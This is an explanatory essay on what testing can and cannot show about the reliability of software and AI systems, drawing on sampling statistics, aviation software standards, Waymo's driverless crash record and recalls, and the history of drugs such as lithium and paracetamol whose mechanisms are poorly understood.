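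A held-out set also becomes less informative as engineers reuse it. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, and test them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Each version can be expected to make 50 errors, but some will make fewer by chance. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the one with the fewest will typically make about 38. The engineers pick that one and report an error rate of 3.8 per cent, although it is no better than the others.

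If they settled on all 20 versions before looking at any scores, they can allow for this. To be 95 per cent confident that none of k scores is off by more than ε, they replace 2/δ in Hoeffding's formula with 2k/δ. With 20 versions and a margin of one percentage point, they need only about 33,400 pictures, compared with 18,400 for a single version.

The adjustment no longer works once the engineers use the results to design the next version. They may notice that the network confuses 1s and 7s in the test set, change the network, test it again and notice something else. Each round carries some information about the test pictures into the design. In the extreme case, they could continue until the network read every test picture correctly and still not know how well it reads others. To avoid this, engineers commonly use one held-out set to choose between versions and test on another only once,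 at the end. The FDA likewise asks whether manufacturers kept the test data away from the people developing the model.

### The four conditions

A test result holds for later use under four conditions:

1. The test cases are representative of those the system will meet.
2. There are enough of them for the failure rate that matters.
3. The system and its surroundings stay the same afterwards.
4. The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

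A smoke alarm can fail to meet the first three conditions. If a tester uses only burning paper, her test cases are not representative, because a smouldering sofa gives off a different kind of smoke. If a landlord tries 10 alarms of the same model and all of them work, he has still not tested enough, because there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if 26% of alarms of that model were faulty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). And an alarm that worked in the test may be useless a year later because the battery has run down or a decorator has painted over the vents.

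The fourth condition is hardly a concern with smoke alarms, because an alarm can't distinguish a tester's smoke from a real fire's. But a restaurant can clean its kitchen when it expects an inspector, so the inspector's report may be completely accurate and still mislead people who eat there the following week.

The third and fourth conditions are worth listing separately from the first because they call for different remedies. A landlord who doubts his 10 alarms can test 300 more, but no number of tests today will show whether somebody will paint over the vents next year. The inspector would also learn no more from another 300 announced visits. One could still treat both conditions as part of the first. If the surroundings change, the earlier test cases no longer represent the cases the system now meets, and if the system can tell when it is being tested, every test case has a feature that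 is missing from real use.

The philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, a question now called the problem of induction. Random sampling justifies this expectation only for the pool that the engineers sampled from, such as last week's letters. To apply the result to next week's letters, they have to assume that these will be similar in the ways that matter.

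Judging whether a change makes an earlier test result unreliable often requires knowledge of the mechanism. A tenant knows that painting over a smoke alarm's vents matters and that hanging new wallpaper does not, because somebody understands how smoke gets into the alarm. With a trained network, nobody may be able to say which changes matter. Engineers can manage without this knowledge if they keep checking fresh random samples, say once a month. However, they then need a supply of correct answers for as long as the system is in use, and they will discover a harmful change only after it has caused some errors.

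### What the rules require

Lawmakers and regulators have begun to write some of these conditions into their rules. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and the data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A company that tested its program on applicants in Finland but meant it for use in Italy as well would have to consider whether the data suit applicants there. If developers build a high-risk system without training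 a model on data, the requirements apply only to the testing data.

Companies do not have to comply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

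Article 10 requires an assessment of how much data a system needs, but it sets no minimum number of test cases and no maximum error rate. One company might regard 400 cases as sufficient and another 40,000. By Hoeffding's formula, the first would know its error rate to within about 7 percentage points and the second to within about 0.7. A single number for all systems would make little sense, since a wrong answer does much more harm in some uses than in others. But the wording leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets "sufficiently".

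The FDA's draft guidance recommends test data that sufficiently represent the device's intended patients. Manufacturers should name the clinics that supplied the data, state when the data were collected, and explain any differences between the development and test data. They may clean up the training data, but they should process the test data only in ways that match real use. For instance, a manufacturer that removed blurred scans from its test set would report a better result than a hospital with blurred scans could expect.

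The FDA also asks how the manufacturer established the right answers and, if doctors supplied them, how many took part, what their qualifications were and how much they disagreed. Disagreement also limits what the sampling calculation can show. If two experts disagree about 5 scans in 100, a manufacturer that takes one expert's verdicts as the truth can't show that its program is wrong only 1 time in 100, however many scans it uses.

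The guidance is a draft from January 2025 and would not be binding even in its final form. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made guidance on AI a priority for fiscal year 2027.

The IMDRF's ten principles cover three of the four conditions. They call for representative data, large enough samples, and monitoring of devices in use so that manufacturers notice when performance declines. One principle is to test the device together with its users, since a doctor may rely on it too much. None covers systems that behave differently when tested. This omission seems reasonable for a program that measures tumours on scans.

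Devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, are harder to fit into this scheme. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on them. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input and is exploring assessments modelled on how clinicians qualify. Sampling avoids the need to test every input, but it requires a pool of realistic cases to draw from. Before release, a manufacturer can only guess what patients will type into a device that accepts any question.

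## How much testing would rule out a rare disaster?

A few thousand letters are enough to test a postcode reader, because its mistakes are fairly common and do little harm. For a failure that could destroy an aircraft, engineers aim for a rate of less than one in a billion flight hours. If airlines flew 5,000 aircraft of one type for 4,000 hours a year each, that would be 20 million hours a year, and a failure with a rate of one in a billion hours would happen about once every 50 years.

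By the rule of three, a system must run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this target. A year has 8,766 hours, so one test rig running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a hundred rigs would need about 3,400. If the system failed once, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

### Ways to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both of NASA's Langley Research Center, examine whether engineers can avoid this arithmetic. They note that software doesn't wear out and fails only when an input triggers a mistake in the program. But inputs arrive more or less at random, so the failures look random too, and engineers can treat each input as a separate random test.

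A flight-control program may take in ten readings a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli work with a target of one failure in a billion such flights, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. To meet that target, the program can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion. They calculate that a single test rig would run for an average of 1.14 million years before showing one failure at that rate, and say that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten such systems at once.

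Testers might be able to shorten the wait by extrapolating from repairs. They run a program until it fails, fix the bug, run it again, and project how the failure rate falls with each repair. Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair, 0.26 per cent after its third and 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair removes about three quarters of the remaining failures, and the testers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). This estimate also assumes that the trend continues unchanged far beyond the six observed repairs.

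Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a test rig can cover 600 days of service in a minute. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait for a failure at the target rate then falls to 1.3 years. With one input an hour, it is 32 years. A program that reads medical scans might be tested this way, if somebody could supply the correct diagnosis for each of the hundreds of millions of test scans. A flight-control program gains nothing, since it already receives ten inputs a second in flight.

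Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. The outcome is then wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. Engineers can therefore use a failure rate they can measure to calculate one that is too low to measure directly, but only if the versions fail independently. For a program that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure at about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions are independent, and anywhere between 0 and 1 in 100 if they are not.

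There is evidence that versions of a program written by different teams do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because the hard parts of a problem are hard for every team.

Testing for longer might not expose the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. In a century of testing, engineers would most likely never see two versions fail together. If they took this as proof that the versions fail independently, they would estimate about 3 such failures in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low.

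Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a more modest target or stop trying to show by experiment that a program meets the original one. A given program may well meet the original target, but testing can't show this, because the test record would look the same if the program failed a thousand times as often.

### What a clean record is worth

A tester may object that she already knows who wrote the program and how similar programs have done. Bayesian statistics lets her use this knowledge. She states how probable she considers each failure rate before the test (her prior), then updates these probabilities using the results. Littlewood and Strigini applied this approach to software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The immediate reason, they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), was that some safety-critical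 systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or per cycle.

Suppose first that she knows nothing. One way to express this is to treat every failure rate λ as equally probable beforehand. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so low rates gain credibility as failure-free hours add up. After t such hours, the probability density of λ is te^(−λt). To get the chance of surviving another s hours, she averages e^(−λs) over this density:

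∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has roughly even odds of getting through another year. The exact figure depends on how we express our ignorance of the failure rate. A common alternative, which gives more weight to low rates at the start, makes the chance 71 per cent.

After a year of testing, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 8,767 for the next hour. That is good enough for a ticket machine. Lowering it to one in a billion would take a billion hours of testing, so the Bayesian method alone does not solve the problem.

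A more optimistic prior can act like extra hours of testing. If the tester's prior is worth b failure-free hours and she then tests for t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is (b + t) / (b + t + s). Suppose she tests for 10,000 hours and then claims a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. Her prior must have been worth 999,990,000 hours, so the test supplied one part in 100,000 of the support for her claim.

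The service record of earlier systems could support that prior, but only if the new system resembles them in whatever made them safe, and somebody has to know what that was. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would also support it, though the specification may itself be wrong.

An engineer who has a proof or a very simple program may think there is probably no dangerous fault at all. Suppose she gives this a 90 per cent chance, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of such a fault drops from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 100 million hours, which is still ten times too often, its probability after the same test is still 10 per cent. Her confidence that this fault is absent has to come entirely from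 the reasons she had before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini consider testing, reliability growth, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They conclude that combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but not claims as strong as these.

### How aviation manages without the proof

Passengers still fly in computer-controlled aircraft, and fewer than one scheduled jet flight in a million has a fatal accident. The industry achieved this rate mostly by means other than statistical testing of the software.

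Designers treat physical breakdowns and design mistakes differently. For breakdowns, they use redundancy. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. They also have to look for anything that could disable all three together. In 1989, an engine fan burst in the tail of a DC-10 over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which ran close together near that engine.

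Redundancy helps less against design mistakes, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing a system from the start so that people can analyse it. The system should have few interacting parts, the failure of one part should affect the others in simple ways, and the system's structure should suit mathematical proof.

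The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do and sets 71 objectives for the highest level. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. People other than the author must do many of the checks. Testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program raises the wing spoilers when the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle, they must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the spoilers rise. Some computer scientists doubt that this requirement is worth its considerable cost.

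DO-178C sets no failure probability for software to meet. It also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from data about a program's development, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). That article notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Aviation regulators thus accept evidence about how people wrote and checked a program in place of evidence about how often it fails. Nobody has measured whether a program that meets all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours.

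After approval, experience in service adds to the evidence. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch the electrical power of their Boeing 787s off and on at regular intervals. A counter in the generator control units' software would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The units were redundant, but they shared this flaw, so all of them could shut down at once. Ordinary tests rarely run that long. Once engineers had found the counter, they knew exactly when the failure would occur and how airlines could prevent it until a software update was ready.

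Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS responded to one faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software worked as specified, so checking the code against the specification would not have revealed the problem. Investigators traced the crashes to the reliance on a single sensor and to mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

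Most of these practices need someone who understands the design. Engineers could see how one burst fan might disable three hydraulic systems only because they knew where the lines ran. A reviewer can trace a requirement to a line of code because a programmer wrote that line for a purpose, but nobody wrote down a purpose for any weight in a trained network. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a typical network performs the same multiplications on every input. A single picture of a digit would run all the code without showing anything about how the network would read another picture.

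Service experience is the exception, because it accumulates whether or not anyone understands the system. But the fleet of 5,000 aircraft would take 150 years to fly 3 billion hours, and by then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times. If engineers understand a change, they can argue that most of the earlier service record still applies.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

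Driverless cars have the longest public safety record of any AI system whose failures can kill. They also have an easier target than aircraft, because human drivers crash so often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes n miles without a death, where

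n = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years for this. That is 11 million hours of driving, compared with 3 billion hours for the aviation target. If one death occurred, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

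Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for. The company publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
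|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any reported injury, it also raises the human rate, because people don't report about a third of these crashes to the police. It can't adjust for the time of day, because there are no suitable figures for how much people drive at each hour. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was to blame.

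Waymo has an interest in the result, but the method has passed peer review. The most recent paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. Companies have to report even slight contact, so the researchers counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have told the police about. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes of automated vehicles qualified, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting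 rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

The average combines very different results from different cities. ConsumerAffairs gives a crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above in Austin, where the sample was small. Anyone predicting the crash rate in a new city has to decide which of these cities it most resembles.

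Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people and people in old cars, so the figures may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a modern car, though a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average taxi may not care where the advantage comes from. Waymo partly answers the objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury than cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

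### What the record shows about deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. Its cars were in roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Neither luck nor any plausible flaw in the comparison is likely to explain a gap of that size.

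Deaths are too rare to analyze in the same way. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly struck a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against an empty Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) dates the third collision to August, so only the other two deaths occurred during the 271 million miles.

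Kalra and Paddock's calculation for a record without deaths therefore does not apply unless crashes that were someone else's fault are excluded, and they would then have to be excluded for human drivers too. At the human rate they used, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat hard on Waymo, because the human rate counts a death in a crash between two ordinary cars once against the miles of both. Even so, the result is compatible with anything from a large improvement to none. Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

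If its cars really are much safer, this could change fairly soon. If a fleet had a fifth of the human death rate, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that 435 million miles of driving would be enough to show it was safer than human drivers. For a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, it would take billions of miles.

The case for fewer deaths rests on other evidence. Waymo points out that its cars do not speed and have no driver to drink or look at a phone. Speeding, drinking and phone use are among the main causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Serious injuries have also fallen sharply, and the crashes that cause them probably resemble fatal ones. Together these are good reasons to expect fewer deaths,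 and they work like a Bayesian tester's prior. They depend on knowing how people die on the road, but not on knowing how a trained network recognises a pedestrian. They do not rule out a kind of failure that human drivers don't have and that nobody thought to simulate.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop and then drive on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the company's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no such trouble before. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do, and a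 waiting car sometimes classified itself as an obstruction to the bus and moved off. By this account, the software change introduced the fault, rather than many millions of miles of driving finally revealing a rare one.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first such incident on 22 September. It updated its cars in November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On this account, the earlier miles were sound evidence about the old software, and the failure is a case of a system changing after the test. Waymo's published crash rates combine all its software versions because, the company says, each version has too few miles to support firm conclusions on its own.

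The violations continued after the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, which was before the release Waymo blamed.

At least one later incident had another cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five cars with human drivers. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026),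 NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

None of this affected the crash rates, because no car hit a child. Crash rates reveal a dangerous habit only after it has hurt someone, so a habit that rarely causes harm can persist for a long time. The bus cameras in Austin recorded the behaviour itself, so the district could see the problem within weeks.

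Two further recalls in 2026 concerned situations that the cars may have encountered too rarely. According to NHTSA (2026), the software could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. Another NHTSA notice reports that the cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and limited freeway driving while it worked on permanent fixes. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even 271 million miles could not have given a crash rate for freeways.

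## Does trust in medicines of unknown mechanism carry over to AI?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and nobody knows how it works. People who defend opaque AI systems often point to such medicines, which patients take because trials showed that they help. Few people consider this reckless. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on what the trials showed, and on whether a trained network is like a medicine in the ways that made the trials informative.

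### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed about a dozen patients with mania. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) attributes his decision to try it to a false theory about uric acid. Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms. For two decades the leading theory was that lithium blocks an enzyme cells need to replenish inositol, a substance they use for signalling. But in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that ebselen, which also blocks the enzyme, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in important animal tests. Belmaker observes that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever system they were studying. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) lists the immune system, biological rhythms and mitochondria among the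 newer candidates.

This ignorance causes problems. Belmaker points out that no laboratory test can predict which patients will respond to lithium, and that chemists have no rational way to design a better version. Early in lithium's history, many heart patients died of lithium poisoning after cardiologists recommended lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. Psychiatrists could use lithium safely only after Mogens Schou, in Denmark, found that they had to measure its level in the blood and keep it within a certain range. He established that range by experiment, without a theory of what lithium does in the brain.

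General anaesthetics have been in use since the 1840s, and more than 300 million patients receive them each year, according to *Windows to Consciousness* (2025). Researchers first thought these drugs acted on the fatty membranes of nerve cells, then on proteins in those membranes, and now they also study whole brain circuits. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (2026) concludes that each drug probably acts on several targets rather than one crucial one, because drugs such as propofol bind to many different receptors. Besides relying on earlier trials, an anaesthetist can watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure throughout the operation and adjust the dose.

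How paracetamol works is also unsettled. *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management* (2025) describes evidence that the body converts the drug, mainly in the brain, into a substance that acts on pain pathways there, but researchers still disagree about how much of the pain relief this explains.

Medicines of unknown mechanism are rarer than people often say. Earlier estimates held that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target, meaning the molecule in the body on which a drug chiefly acts, and that up to 18 per cent had no well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) started with 1,382 drugs in the DrugBank database. After setting aside special cases, such as drugs applied to the skin, they found 78 with no listed target. They then used software to compare the structure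 of each drug with molecules known to bind to some 2,500 targets, and searched the scientific literature. For most of the drugs, somebody had already published a plausible target that the database had not recorded. They could find no target for only 13 drugs, about 1 per cent of the original 1,382, including metformin, one of the most widely prescribed medicines in the world.

Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a drug's target is far from enough to know its mechanism, since the drug may work through several targets at once. Accepted explanations can also be wrong. Pharmacologists attributed the effects of the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide to two families of receptors, but the team's tests found that it had almost no effect on either.

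According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* (2021), the FDA can approve a drug with an unknown mechanism if the drug is safe and shows some benefit, although a well-understood mechanism may shorten the second phase of trials.

### What a randomised trial establishes

If 1,000 people with back pain take a new pill and 700 feel better after a month, that is weak evidence that the pill works, because back pain often goes away by itself. Comparing them with people who decided against the pill would not help much, since those people may have been in less pain to begin with. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each person to take the pill or a placebo, a dummy that looks the same. Any initial differences between the two groups in age, genes or anything else, including things nobody has thought of, are then due to luck. If 700 out of 1,000 improve with the pill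 and 600 out of 1,000 with the placebo, either the pill helped or luck produced the gap, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 trials.

The engineers in the sorting office picked the letters to test at random, so they could draw conclusions about the rest of the week's post. In a drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, which lets them conclude that the drug caused the difference among the participants. The participants themselves are usually volunteers who meet the entry rules, not a random sample, and those rules often exclude pregnant women and people with other illnesses. To apply the result to anyone else, a doctor has to assume that the patient's body works much like the participants' bodies.

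A held-out test of an AI system provides less evidence than a randomised trial. It measures how often the system is right, but not whether patients are better off when doctors use it, because doctors may ignore its correct answers or follow its wrong ones. Randomised trials of AI can measure this. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI system. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings with it. Finding more cancers does not always save more lives, but this evidence is much closer to the evidence that supports a medicine than a score on stored images would be.

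### When theory misleads, and when tests do

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have more are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore gave such patients drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its organisers gave the drugs to every patient, kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, a result this bad for the drugs would occur about once in 10,000 trials.

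CAST supports putting testing before theory, because the explanation sounded right and only a trial showed that acting on it killed people. But doctors who prescribed these drugs before CAST also had test results. The drugs reliably suppressed extra heartbeats, and doctors treated this as a substitute for evidence that patients lived longer. AI developers run the same risk when they treat a benchmark score as a substitute for evidence that a system is useful or safe.

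Tests can also mislead when they measure the right thing in the wrong subjects. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to activate certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher relative to body weight. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail, though they survived. The monkeys had seemed suitable because the part of the receptor that the antibody binds to is the same in both species. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries this receptor in people but not in those monkeys.

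Testing more monkeys would not have prevented this, because they differed from people in a relevant way that nobody had noticed, but better knowledge of the mechanism might have. Yet the developers already understood the drug much better than anyone understands lithium, and their knowledge that the receptors matched made the monkey results look reassuring. Regulators drew a mostly procedural lesson. They now advise researchers to choose the first dose in people more cautiously, and to give a risky new drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

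### The case for putting accuracy first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to defend opaque AI. Critics had demanded that a medical program justify its advice as a human expert would. London replied that structural engineers can justify a bridge's design because they know what makes bridges stand or fall, but that medicine has no such complete knowledge. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers usually had a theory of why each would work. London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful tests of whether something works are better evidence than explanations of why it should.

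He adds that insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 of the people being screened have a tumour, and an opaque program would find 950 of the tumours while a readable one would find 900. A hospital that chooses the readable program misses 50 more tumours, and needs to show what benefit to its patients makes up for this.

London wants regulators to limit each AI program to the tasks for which studies have shown it to be accurate, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants researchers to compare a program with existing care in trials that measure patients' outcomes before doctors use it, and to keep checking it afterwards.

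Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues made a similar case in 2021, citing paracetamol as a drug that doctors trust because of trials rather than a known mechanism. They also doubt that the usual explanations of AI outputs are much use. A program may highlight the area of a chest X-ray that most influenced its result, but the highlighting does not show which feature of that area mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves.

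The history of paracetamol is less reassuring than this example suggests. According to *Paracetamol* (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026), the drug relieves acute pain and fever. Doctors also came to recommend it for back pain and osteoarthritis, partly by extrapolating from acute pain. Later trials found little or no benefit for either condition, yet paracetamol remains one of the most commonly prescribed drugs for both. Overdoses also turned out to be a leading cause of acute liver failure. London's rule of relying on a system only for tested uses would have prevented the mistaken recommendations, but the medical profession did not manage to follow such a rule even for one of its most familiar drugs.

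Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that understanding a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, whereas being able to run it at will is both. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. The engineers who build these machines, however, do know how they work. Shen adopts the view that trust is the expectation that a system will keep a contract, and asks how probable this is given everything people know about the system's behaviour. If testers have plenty of cases from the intended use, they can estimate the probability directly. Otherwise, they have to infer it from how the model behaves elsewhere. He grants that interpretability can require less data and work better when nobody has spelled out the contract.

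His argument assumes that a model gives the same output for the same input anywhere and at any time. A model that uses random numbers fits this description if those numbers count as part of the input. The assumption is correct for a fixed set of weights, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. It also stops applying to a product once the company replaces the model behind it.

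Researchers publicly debated the same question at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2017. Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that interpretability is not necessary in machine learning because thorough testing can give people enough confidence. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it is necessary, and Caruana could draw on a case from his own work.

### The patients with asthma

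The pneumonia network that Durán mentions came from a 1990s research project that trained several models to predict which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. The network was among the most accurate. Another model, made of rules that people could read, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could explain this. Patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. The network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

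In 2015, Caruana and colleagues published a readable model of pneumonia risk that was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with. It gave asthma the same misleading effect, and a history of chest pain a similar one. Because each factor had its own visible curve or score, doctors could find such patterns and correct them by hand.

London thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this case, because the forecast was correct for patients who receive the usual care. He wants researchers to test a program on the decision doctors will use it for, and regulators to discourage other uses.

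A trial of that decision might still miss the problem. Suppose that 10,000 pneumonia patients receive the usual care, another 10,000 are admitted or sent home on the program's advice, and each group includes 500 patients with asthma. With the usual care, 25 patients with asthma and 950 others die. With the program, 75 patients with asthma die after being sent home, but only 760 others die, because hospitals have more beds for the sickest of them. The researchers would see total deaths fall from 975 to 835 and conclude that the program works, although three times as many patients with asthma died. They would discover this only if they thought to count those patients separately. Doctors who read the rule could see the danger without risking anyone's life.

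Reading a model helps only if the reader's medical knowledge is correct. If a readable model in 1985 had contained the rule that drugs suppressing extra heartbeats increase the risk of death, many cardiologists would probably have deleted it as an obvious error.

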